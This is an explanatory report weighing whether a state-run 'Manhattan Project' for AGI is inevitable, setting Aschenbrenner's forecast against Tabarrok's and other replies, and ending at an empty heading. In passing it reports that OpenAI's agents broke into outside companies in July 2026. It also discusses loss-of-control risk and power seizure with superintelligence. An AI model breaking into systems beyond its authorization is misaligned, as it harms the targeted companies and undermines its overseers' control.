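# Whether a Manhattan Project-style state program for artificial general intelligence is inevitable

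## What a Manhattan Project for AGI would be, and what "inevitable" can mean

The Manhattan Project was the secret program in which the United States built the first atomic bombs, between 1942 and 1946. Since 2024, several American writers and officials have used its name for a government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some of them recommend such a program, others predict it, and a few call it inevitable because they think no government would leave a technology of such military importance to private companies. Critics reply that governments can simply buy AI from industry, or that calling an AI race inevitable helps to start one.

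According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an advocacy report on how to secure such a program, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before it reached a wider public in June 2024. That month Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that includes the chapter *IV. The Project*. Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Politicians in Washington readily make this comparison. In June 2009, for example, the House of Representatives voted down, 256 to 172, a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence".

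### The original project

After scientists warned that Germany might be building an atomic bomb, President Franklin Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an American one in January 1942 and final approval that December. To build it, the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District, named after its first offices in New York and run by General Leslie Groves. The Army built uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State and a design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The construction camp at Hanford housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

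The Manhattan Project had one goal and one customer, the government. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), treats this as the main reason the model transfers badly to energy, where goals conflict and private buyers decide what succeeds. The project was also highly secret. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about it, and in February 1944 congressional leaders approved effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for.

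People who want a Manhattan Project for AI usually cite the original's size, often as 130,000 workers and 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Both figures are sound if readers are careful about what they measure. The first comes from the Department of Energy's official history, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reproduces. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein checked the project's once-secret personnel report and found a peak of 125,310 in June 1944, counting only contractors' employees. So 130,000 is a fair round number for a single month. Because turnover was so heavy, he estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb by the end of the war, or one American in 250.

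The spending figure comes from the Congressional Research Service, which put the total at $2.2 billion over five years (about $22 billion in 2008 dollars) and the peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal spending. The Service dated that peak to 1946, which looks like a mistake. A reader's comment under Wellerstein's article gives monthly figures from the official history that the Service used, and they show $939 million in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946. Spending in 1946 was therefore only about a third of 0.4 percent of GDP, so that percentage must belong to 1944.

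Private companies did much of this work. At Hanford the chemical firm du Pont manufactured the uranium slugs (Department of Energy 2013), and the 125,310 people Wellerstein counts were on contractors' payrolls. The Manhattan Project was still a state program because the government chose its goal, paid for it, commanded it, and took everything the plants made.

### What an AI version would have to gather and guard

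Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, likewise places AGI at the human level and superintelligence beyond it. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, and his Project would build both. Kannegieter (2024) describes the AGI in Aschenbrenner's essays as technology that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above human level, but thinks that Aschenbrenner's assumptions need more scrutiny.

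A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the file has the model without having to repeat the training. Secrecy matters so much to Aschenbrenner because a spy who stole the weights of a superintelligence would have the superintelligence itself. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs the models, and for the most advanced ones it means huge buildings full of specialized chips. A state program would try to guard the weights and gather the compute in one place.

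Compute is the closest thing AI has to uranium, but the comparison is loose. Ankit Panda, a nuclear-policy scholar, discusses it in a paper for a February 2026 Federation of American Scientists roundtable, published in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Inspectors can use physics to estimate how much plutonium or enriched uranium is enough to worry about. Nobody can give such a figure for compute, because data, training methods and model design also affect how dangerous a system is.

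### Degrees of state involvement

People who argue over a "Manhattan Project for AGI" often have different degrees of government involvement in mind. In the lightest form, the government is a customer. The US Defense Department was a customer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and by February 2026 the two were in open dispute over the company's safeguards. A customer can press its supplier hard, but the company decides what to build and can sell it to others.

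A regulator writes rules for models it neither builds nor buys, as the European Union does with its AI Act. Hatz traces the Act's approach to product-safety law.

In a contractor relationship, such as the Pentagon's with Boeing, the government orders a weapon and pays for its development, while the company keeps its shareholders and its other business. Boeing can sell airliners to anyone but, as Aschenbrenner points out, it can sell stealth fighters only to the government. He also says that the B-29 bomber, which Boeing made in partnership with the military, cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. If so, the Manhattan Project was not the most expensive American weapons program of the war, which weakens the analogy a little. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues more broadly that most military technologies do not fit the Manhattan pattern.

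Under soft nationalization, the companies stay private on paper, but the government controls them through contracts, security rules, emergency powers or equity stakes. The security measures Aschenbrenner wants would alone come close to soft nationalization. The state would vet researchers and monitor them constantly, make them work in a sealed facility for handling secrets, limit their freedom to leave, and physically protect the data centers.

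A merged consortium goes further and combines the laboratories. Aschenbrenner sketches a joint venture between the big cloud-computing companies, the AI laboratories and the government, which the laboratories would join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He concedes in a footnote that this would give private companies an unprecedented role in a weapon of mass destruction, since companies today help develop parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one.

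Under full state ownership, the government owns both the plants and what they produce, as it did at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. The Department of Energy still owns and manages the federal property at those sites, according to its *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*.

In this report, "state program" and "Manhattan Project for AGI" both mean a centralized effort to build AGI or superintelligence that a government directs and largely pays for. The definition includes full state ownership and a merged consortium under government direction. It excludes buying AI, regulating it, and ordinary defense contracting in which several companies compete and follow their own research plans. Soft nationalization qualifies in some cases. Placing guards and requiring background checks at a laboratory would not create a state program, because the laboratory would still set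 its own plans. A government that used emergency powers to pool several companies' chips under one director would have created one, even if the companies remained privately owned.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* defines such a project differently, with three conditions: the US government starts it, it pools private AI resources such as compute, and total investment in compute reaches about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. The last condition no longer distinguishes a state program from ordinary business. At 0.4 percent of GDP, the investment would be roughly $120 billion a year in today's American economy, and the Federation of American Scientists put current investment in AI data centers above $400 billion. Even if much of that money goes abroad, companies have reached this scale without a state program, so the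 definition used here leaves out size.

Aschenbrenner's definition is much looser. He says that the Project need not involve literal nationalization, and that the Pentagon's relationship with the laboratories might look like the one it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few large defense contracts could then count as a Manhattan Project for AGI, though they would not under Epoch AI's definition or the one adopted here. Several participants in the Federation's roundtable thought the Manhattan comparison misleading because the US government is not the main builder of these systems.

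### Four claims inside "inevitable"

The word "inevitable" causes as much confusion as the phrase "Manhattan Project". Someone who calls a state program inevitable may be making any of these claims:

1. Some heavy state role in advanced AI will come.
2. A centralized state program to build AGI will come.
3. Such a program will come if AGI proves militarily decisive, meaning that it gives its holder a lead that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist or deter.
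4. No choice that anyone makes now can prevent such a program.

The prediction of a heavy state role is the easiest to believe, because licensing rules and large military contracts would be enough to make it true. A centralized program would require more, because the government would have to combine the work and direct it, which it does not do for most of what it buys.

The conditional claim leaves open whether AGI will be decisive, so a person who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, can accept it and still expect no program. AGI could also become decisive without officials ever knowing it. Panda suggests that AI may never have its "Hiroshima moment" and may instead improve step by step while armies and businesses absorb it. In that case, a government that would certainly have acted on proof might never receive any.

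A high probability that a state program will happen does not show that no choice can prevent it. Suppose a president has promised to sign a popular bill tomorrow. The bill will almost certainly become law, but the president could still veto it. Likewise, a forecaster might give a state program a 90 percent chance while thinking that Congress, or an agreement with China, could still prevent it. To show that nothing can prevent the program, one would have to explain why neither Congress nor such an agreement could.

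Aschenbrenner moves between all four claims in one chapter. He writes that superintelligence will in some way belong to the domain of national security (a heavy state role), that the research team will move to a secure location by 2028 at the latest (a centralized program), and that the federal government would of course step in if a laboratory developed superintelligence tomorrow (the conditional claim). He also writes that the Project will be "the necessary, indeed the only plausible, response", which comes close to saying that nobody has a choice. The conditional claim is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the government would run a program to build superintelligence. If a company had already built it, the government could step in by seizing the weights or posting guards.

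He also says that his main claim is descriptive, and that whether the Project turns out well remains open. Whether a state program will happen is indeed a separate question from whether it should. But he also advises that an earlier start seems better if the program is inevitable, and that advice depends on the strongest of the four claims. If a program is only likely, officials who start early on his advice may be causing the thing he forecast. Whether such forecasts change the odds is a third question.

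A person can accept one of the four claims without accepting the others. Marian Holt, a hypothetical example, spent her career buying aircraft for the Air Force. She expects that by 2030 Congress will license the largest training runs, engineers at the leading laboratories will need security clearances, and the Pentagon will be the industry's biggest customer. She is therefore confident that a heavy state role is coming.

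She does not expect a centralized program. In her experience, the Air Force got better aircraft when two firms competed for the contract, and she thinks officials will keep three or four laboratories in competition for the same reason. She also rejects the conditional claim that the state would create a centralized program if AGI proved decisive. By the time anyone could prove that, she argues, thousands of businesses would already be running AGI, and merging rival research teams would take a year when months might decide the contest. She thinks a president in a hurry would take control of who may use the models and leave the laboratories where they are. In her view, the claim that nobody can prevent a program is plainly false, because Congress could refuse to fund it.

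Holt may be wrong about any of this, but her views are consistent. Suppose the Pentagon signs a $50 billion contract with one laboratory and posts soldiers at its data centers. Someone who used "Manhattan Project" to mean only a heavy state role would say the inevitable had happened. Holt would reply that she had predicted the contract and the soldiers, and that this was still not a Manhattan Project.

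## The case that a state program will come whatever anyone prefers

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for this view in June 2024, in *Situational Awareness*. He told it as a story about the next few years, but the reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
2. American officials will come to see this, most likely after some frightening events.
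3. Officials who see it will not leave superintelligence to start-ups.
4. So the government will run a project to build it, in some form, by 2027 or 2028.

The forecast could come true even if the first premise is false, because governments act on what they believe. Officials who feared superintelligence enough might start a project even if the technology later fell short of their expectations. Officials might also never start one if superintelligence were decisive but arrived before they understood it.

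### Why superintelligence might decide a war

Aschenbrenner defends the military premise in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an earlier chapter of the series, and defended it again that June in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that once AI can do the job of an AI researcher, a company could run the equivalent of 100 million of them and perhaps make a decade's progress in a year. The resulting superintelligent systems would then be used to develop weapons, and a century of military technology might arrive in less than ten years. A lead of two or three years would then equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress.

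Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead of 20 or 30 years can matter. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, which were good but hardly miraculous.

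Unlike Iraq, though, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so an advantage over them is decisive only if it also prevents retaliation. Aschenbrenner expects that it would, because better sensors would find their submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage their missile launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. These are guesses about inventions that nobody has made, and he told Patel that he was unsure how easily the advantage would come. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the survival of nuclear deterrence among the ways a US project could miss its goal.

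This doubt bears more on whether a project would be worthwhile than on whether one will happen. A president who saw a 10% chance that China would learn to find American submarines would probably not wait for better evidence.

### Two precedents for acting late

Aschenbrenner thought Washington was asleep when he wrote, and he offers two examples of it waking up.

In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner recalls that in late February 2020 Covid infections were growing exponentially, yet the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the whole country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10 percent of GDP by his count. He concludes that a government's inaction while a threat is small is poor evidence of what it will do when the threat is close. AGI, he argues, went from a fringe subject to Senate hearings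 in 2023, and a couple more such years would be enough to make the government act. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027.

Aschenbrenner thinks the government finally committed to the atomic bomb because most of the relevant scientists had come to believe in it, and he expects the same to happen with AGI as each new model convinces more of the doubters. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent Roosevelt a letter about the bomb, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, and the government responded by forming an Advisory Committee on Uranium. But Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 (about $135,000 today) to support his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, and the American committee ignored the British report for months. Aschenbrenner dates the full effort to December 1941, but Roosevelt gave his final approval only a year later,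 so the delay was, if anything, longer than Aschenbrenner suggests.

Covid is good evidence of how large a late government response can be, but poor evidence of what form it would take. Through Operation Warp Speed, the government committed in advance to buying vaccines that companies developed, rather than taking over the companies. Patel called this a private-sector effort and the only part of the Covid response that worked. Aschenbrenner answered that the Project would look closer to Operation Warp Speed, with all the companies taking part. He went on to defend merging the laboratories, but his answer was still a large concession, because a program in which several companies pursue their own designs for a guaranteed buyer is not centralized.

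The bomb is also an awkward precedent because no company was building one in 1939, so the government could either start a program or go without. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* treats this as the crucial difference, since Washington initiated and oversaw the whole atomic enterprise but did neither for AI. The historian Adam Tooze adds, in an Arabic-language column titled "Artificial Intelligence Is Not the New 'Manhattan Project'", that research budgets moved from the public to the private sector after the Cold War, so the leading figures in AI are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. Officials today would have to take over an existing industry, and the history of 1939 to 1941 has no example of that.

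The government eventually acted in both examples. Scientists reached a consensus on climate change long ago, but no crash program followed, and the House voted down a proposed one for energy in 2009. Aschenbrenner cites climate treaties as a reason to doubt that countries will agree to restrain AI, but the same record is evidence against the idea that expert consensus is enough to mobilize a government.

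He could fairly reply that climate change never produced a shock like Pearl Harbor. His forecast relies heavily on shocks, and the ones he names are an AI that helps novices make biological weapons, an AI that hacks critical systems on its own, and the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading laboratories. Something close to the hacking example happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, and the White House responded with an accord that puts third-party evaluators inside the laboratories, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). He never claimed that a single shock would be enough, but the government answered this one with more oversight and left the companies in charge of their own research.

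### What Aschenbrenner thinks only a state can do

Patel asked people who work on AI policy in Washington how likely nationalization was, and they told him it was rare and legally difficult. When he asked about superintelligence, they supposed the government would nationalize it. Aschenbrenner said this summed up his own view. A few unnamed people answering a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but it is easy to believe without them that officials will not leave superintelligence to start-ups.

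Officials who refuse to leave AGI to private companies could still license those companies, guard them, take custody of their models or forbid the work altogether, instead of starting a Project. Aschenbrenner argues that the refusal leads to a Project because there are jobs he thinks no company can do. Each of these jobs plainly needs a state, but may not need the state to run the development.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from building weapons with superintelligence of their own. As with civilian nuclear power, America would share the peaceful benefits with countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules, and it would enforce the terms. Only a government can make and enforce such a bargain, but it would not have to employ AI researchers to do so. The American government polices the spread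 of nuclear weapons while private companies run nuclear power stations. If enforcement meant shutting down a dangerous system abroad, the military would need command of a very capable model, which it could buy, as it buys stealth fighters.

Aschenbrenner's main argument is that model weights must be protected from spies. He told Patel that AI companies in 2024 could not resist even ordinary industrial espionage, but that a private company could learn to. Quantitative trading firms manage it, although one of their employees could give away most of a firm's advantage in an hour's phone call. He does not think any company could withstand the full effort of China's Ministry of State Security, and he cites the Russian hackers who got into Microsoft executives' email as evidence of companies' limits. Defending against the ministry would require keeping the computers off the internet and inspecting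 all the hardware, in addition to guards and background checks. He concludes that security alone is, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary.

That conclusion is too strong, because defense contractors already make secret weapons in guarded buildings with cleared staff. The blogger Philipp Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories to be as secure as the B-21 bomber, which a private company, Northrop Grumman, builds. Patel also doubted that a government project would keep its secrets, and Aschenbrenner replied only that nobody but the government does this kind of work.

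Aschenbrenner does not spell out a better argument for why security would lead to a state program. Computers that are off the internet cannot serve paying customers, so a company that kept its best model on them would lose the sales that were supposed to fund it. The government is the obvious candidate to make up the difference, and once it is paying for most of the work, it will probably want to direct that work. The company could reduce the loss by selling older models from other data centers, so this argument makes a state program more likely but not inevitable.

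Aschenbrenner also sees a role for the state in making safety decisions under pressure. He expects an "intelligence explosion", a period of perhaps a year in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Someone would then have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay the next training run by three months while intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen the model weights and was racing ahead. He thinks that regulators who spend years writing standards could not make such decisions, and that competing companies would not dare to pause alone. He is not confident that a government project would make them competently.

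Whoever made these decisions would need secret intelligence, a detailed understanding of the models, and the power to stop every laboratory at once. A president could have the intelligence, and the power if Congress granted it, without the government owning a laboratory. A detailed understanding of the models is harder to get from outside, though inspectors inside the companies could supply some of it. The case for direct control is stronger if events move too fast to consult an inspector, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner predicts.

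Aschenbrenner's strongest argument concerns who would control superintelligence. He thinks that a chief executive who had it might be able to overthrow the US government, and that in laboratories with poor internal controls an ordinary employee could misuse it unnoticed. Americans do not let company bosses command nuclear weapons. Courts, Congress and soldiers who refuse illegal orders restrain the government that does command them, and Aschenbrenner argues that these checks have held for more than 200 years. He says that an AI laboratory's special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. (He appears to mean the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.) Patel objected that a president could use the same technology to seize power. That is a serious reason to doubt that the Project would be good, but it gives officials no reason to leave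 the power with a company.

The comparison with nuclear weapons supports Aschenbrenner here. Companies may make parts of a bomb but never hold a finished one, and this rule has no equivalent for AI because a company that finishes training a model has the whole thing. If the government insists that no private company may hold superintelligence even for a day, it has to take charge before training ends.

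The government could take charge without merging the AI companies. Soldiers could guard the data centers and officials could control access to the finished models, while the companies kept competing to build them. Patel proposed a lighter arrangement, in which many companies would continue to operate but would clear each big training run with the president's national security adviser. Aschenbrenner asked in response whether Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would then be the one to launch a cyberattack on Chinese data centers. He clearly should not be, but the government could make that decision, just as it already decides when to use weapons that private companies make.

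### What would count against the forecast

Aschenbrenner's prediction is hard to disprove because he would count a contract or a joint venture as the Project. He also told Patel that companies would play the leading role. He could therefore say that the Project had arrived if the laboratories had large military contracts and some government guards, but remained rivals with their own research plans and sold mainly to the public.

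On this loose reading, Aschenbrenner's forecast fails only if superintelligence arrives while the government is no more than a buyer and a regulator. The reply *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* predicts this outcome, describing the government as a "mere customer" of most technologies with military uses. The forecast can be tested this way, but the test is easy to pass because most people who expect superintelligence also expect the government to do more than buy and regulate it.

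His more specific predictions are much easier to check. He wrote that the leading laboratories would merge, that Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power, and that the core researchers would move to a secure site, with the Project under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. If AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2028, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are still competitors who choose their own research plans, this specific forecast will have failed, no matter how many contracts the three have signed.

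If AI progress stalls first, neither version will be tested. Aschenbrenner told Patel that his story was only the most likely course of the decade, and that the companies might run short of training data and never reach AGI. That condition is reasonable, but he should mention it when he calls the Project inevitable.

### Whether "inevitable" means "good"

Aschenbrenner titled the last part of his chapter "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". He thinks the outcome depends on three things people can still influence: whether the government takes AGI seriously a couple of years before the intelligence explosion or in the middle of it, which allies join, and whether the people in charge are competent. His model for the alliance is the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. He told Patel that he had very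 mixed feelings about a government project.

He was also less certain in conversation than in writing. When Patel pressed him on whether the government could do the job, he replied: "This is reasonably likely, and not enough people are thinking about it." He conceded that the government's role could have been smaller if AGI had arrived in 2005, when the United States had no serious rival, though he thought Russia and other states would still have made tight security necessary. On his account, then, superintelligence would bring about the Project only if Washington also feared somebody else's superintelligence.

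Readers have found it hard to separate his forecast from his advice. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes him as someone who "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project, and Dubach reads him as calling for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. He is partly responsible for the confusion, since the chapter repeats that "we will need the government" and advises an early start. He has also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). The firm gives him a reason to want people to take AGI seriously, but no obvious reason to want the state to take over companies it might invest in.

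### Expecting a state role without the Project

Barnett and Scher also think the US government is likely to race to build AI far smarter than human experts and try to control its development everywhere, but they consider this too dangerous to attempt. They expect today's light regulation to end because governments will get more involved as AI becomes important to militaries and economies. A national project, in their view, would carry a high risk of loss of control (AI acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop), war and a lasting bad political order. They rate only the risk of misuse as low, since a single project could keep its models away from terrorists. They see haste as the main danger, because people who rush have little time to notice that something has gone wrong.

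Their "likely" is weaker support for Aschenbrenner than it seems. They took the scenario from stories that he and Amodei had told, so it is not an independent forecast. They also define the scenario broadly enough to include a government that champions one private developer, and they say softer versions are possible.

Barnett and Scher expect a state program but are trying to prevent it. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually to use it. A government unwilling to leave superintelligence to start-ups could consistently ban everyone from building it. Much of the preparation would be the same, since a government needs to control exports of advanced chips and protect model weights whether it is racing or halting. Barnett and Scher suggest that a government pursuing a national project could switch to enforcing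 a halt if it found its own strategy too dangerous.

Aschenbrenner thinks a halt would not last. He told Patel that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because both sides already had thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building more gained little. If both sides had agreed to have none, a single hidden bomb would have upset the balance. He thinks a halt on AGI would be like the second case, because a country that secretly raced ahead for three months might win outright. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States and its allies were clearly ahead. His objection is good if a lead of months is decisive and inspectors cannot see what a rival is doing. Patel doubted the second condition, because satellites can see large data centers, which cannot be moved.

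Other writers expect the government to take control of AGI while companies build it. The forum post *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that governments can control AGI without building it because they still have a monopoly on force. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues in more detail that a company is unlikely to become a world power on its own, because its government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does, and can seize it or threaten to once it becomes too powerful. If this is right, Aschenbrenner's fear of a chief executive overthrowing the state is much less urgent. But the government has to notice in time, and a very fast intelligence explosion might give it only weeks to do so.

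In March 2025 another forum post, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, argued that existing American law is probably enough for such a takeover and that informal supervision could grow as AGI came closer. An official might begin by asking a laboratory for monthly briefings, later sit in on decisions about new models, and end up with a veto that has no basis in statute. The post also reports that people in AI safety disagree about the timing, with some certain that governments will step in soon enough to matter and others equally certain that they won't.

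Governments also have a practical reason not to merge the labs. Patel asked who would decide how to train the next model after at least three teams with their own methods were combined, and why anyone would expect this to speed America up. Aschenbrenner pointed to Google's merger of its Brain and DeepMind labs, which was somewhat messy but turned out well. Patel replied that those two already belonged to the same company and had merged much earlier in the process.

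By 2026 public figures were discussing nationalization openly, but few of them made Aschenbrenner's argument. In March, Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project. He did not seem to think this likely, and called instead for a close partnership between governments and companies. Barnett and Scher hold almost the reverse position, expecting a project but not wanting one. The chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, came closer to a prediction. He warned, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, that nationalization would follow if Silicon Valley both took away white-collar jobs and let down the military. This would make voters' anger at least as important as any fear of China.

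In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the government should take the companies over, but he does not predict that it will. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose public ownership if investors abandon the two companies, so that the models serve democratic values instead of profit. A government that followed their advice would own a leading AI laboratory, but it could do so without trying to build superintelligence.

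## The case that governments can remain customers

In July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* that Aschenbrenner's forecast would not follow even if its premises were true. He found it believable that soaring investment will produce AGI and that no army will be able to compete without it. But people could once have said much the same about electricity, which spread fast, made the countries that had it far stronger, and became essential to modern armies. Private inventors and firms developed it without a Manhattan Project, and by Tabarrok's account private firms still produce and use most of it. He makes the same point about explosives, steel, computing and the internet. Governments could hardly fight a war without these things, but they mostly buy them, often without being the biggest buyer.

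These technologies all grew rapidly and were militarily necessary, but none had a state program. Tabarrok therefore reasons that those two conditions are not enough to cause one, and looks for something else that set the atomic bomb apart.

### What an army has to keep secret

Tabarrok answers that a weapon's secrets lie in the last stages of its production. A B-2 stealth bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival with plenty of both still cannot build one without the right engineers and blueprints. The Air Force can therefore leave the early stages open and guard only the last few. Taking over the power companies would cost a great deal and protect no secrets. He regards nuclear weapons as an outlier because governments oversee far more of their supply chain than they do for other weapons.

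Suppose the US Navy wanted software to plan submarine patrols. It could buy a commercial model, run it on its own classified computers, and give it decades of sonar recordings and patrol records. A foreign navy could buy the same model but would not have this data, which the US Navy already knows how to guard.

Tabarrok oversimplifies the history. As a commenter on his post noted, the internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the Defense Department's research agency funded and universities mostly built. Computing also has military roots. *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* (Kreps 2026) opens a series on American defense technologies that came out of wartime. Britain and France nationalized their electricity industries in the 1940s. Governments have also commandeered general services in emergencies. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the defense analyst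 Iskander Rehman notes that Abraham Lincoln nationalized the telegraph network and requisitioned railways during the Civil War, and that the federal government took control of the merchant marine in the Second World War.

None of this amounts to a Manhattan Project. The universities that built ARPANET stayed universities, the British and French governments took over power stations that already worked, and Lincoln wanted to use a telegraph that others had invented. Tabarrok is right that governments did not centralize the development of these technologies, but he goes too far in calling the government a "mere customer", because it has also been a patron, an owner and, in wartime, a commander.

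Tabarrok also concedes less to Aschenbrenner than he seems to. He accepts that AGI will be essential to military competition, but Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of two or three years would be decisive. Electricity was essential, but a three-year lead in building power stations did not enable any country to disarm its neighbors. The examples show that military importance does not by itself produce a state program, but they leave open what a government would do about a technology it expected to win a war outright. To answer that, Tabarrok needs a reason to think AGI will resemble electricity.

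### A finished weapon or a raw material

His reason is that a lot of work lies between a trained model and anything a soldier can use. He thinks AGI will be more like "intelligence on tap", which thousands of organizations will combine with their own tools, equipment and knowledge to make different things. A government could then protect its military uses of AGI without controlling the industry that supplied it. He agrees that governments would fight to lock everyone else out if AGI were instead a single powerful system that could do any task on command.

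Tabarrok draws his evidence from Aschenbrenner, who wrote that models are "hobbled" when they come out of training. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the real software-engineering problems in SWE-bench, and the software that the coding product Devin added around the model raised this to between 14 and 23 percent. Devin therefore did not need its own model, and Tabarrok thinks a defense ministry could also build on a model it does not own. Aschenbrenner also complained that chatbots know too little about the people and firms that use them. Tabarrok replies that an army would supply this knowledge itself and keep it secret.

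The coding scores are weak support, because Aschenbrenner expected developers to add the missing tools soon. He wrote that work on turning models into agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had barely begun. A shortcoming of models in 2024 is little evidence about AGI. The point about knowledge holds up better, because even a brilliant recruit at a weapons laboratory can do little until someone tells her what the laboratory is building.

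Rehman cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy, and that a country's ability to absorb them often matters more than inventing them first. If so, a two-year lead in AGI might produce no decisive advantage, and Washington would have less reason to seize the industry. But electricity spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories and learn new jobs. AGI as Aschenbrenner imagines it could do much of that redesigning itself, so earlier technologies are an uncertain guide to how fast it would spread.

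### The training cluster and the stolen file

In the best reply under Tabarrok's post, a commenter who worked at an AI start-up asked which step in making AGI Washington could stop China from copying. He doubted that it was the last step, because a few engineers at his company had needed only some months to build good software around a model. He thought the hard part was making the chips and assembling a cluster worth roughly $100 billion to train the model. He argued that the atomic bomb had a similar choke point, since enriching uranium was the difficult step and one that other countries could watch, while electricity and the internet had none. He took American restrictions on exports of advanced chips as a sign that the government already saw it this way.

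This reverses Tabarrok's method, which works if the early stages are easy for everyone and the last ones are hard. If the last stages are easy, a government has to guard the early ones, where the AI companies work.

However, a government can guard a choke point without owning it. Export controls are regulation, and companies have kept designing and selling chips under them. The choke point is also already largely under American control, since US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent, according to Foreign Affairs. The commenter thought it inevitable that the military and the intelligence agencies would get involved, but only "fairly plausible" that they would nationalize the companies and run something like the Manhattan Project.

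Theft is a harder problem for Tabarrok's argument. A spy who copies a model's weights has the result of the whole $100 billion effort, whereas one who learns how a power station works still has to build it. If the software around a model costs little to build, the spy could be using the stolen model within a few months. In Tabarrok's terms, the raw material would itself be worth stealing, unlike the current in a power line. The same commenter expected that methods for training models more cheaply would become vital secrets too, which would bring the researchers who know them inside the government's security perimeter.

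Stolen weights need hardware to run on, and another participant pointed out that a country with a fraction of the chips would get only a fraction of the work out of them. A third suggested that an AI doing research might need frequent retraining to keep up with new discoveries, so a stolen copy would soon be too outdated for the most demanding work. The retraining argument is speculation, and it would not help much against a thief who needed the model for one attack. Still, these points suggest that weights are worth less to a rival without compute than the comparison with a stolen bomb implies.

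The same participant described how governments might remain customers because they acted too late, whereas Tabarrok treats buying AI as the sensible choice of a government that understands its options. This could happen if the first AI good enough to frighten officials can also do AI research, and many companies and countries already have the chips and published methods to build their own. By the time a government acted, it would be too late to take control, and shutting down the leading company would gain the government perhaps a year. Governments would have years to bring the largest concentrations of chips under their control if the first alarming systems could do many ordinary jobs but not research, and if better ones required far more compute.

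### Agents that supply their own tools

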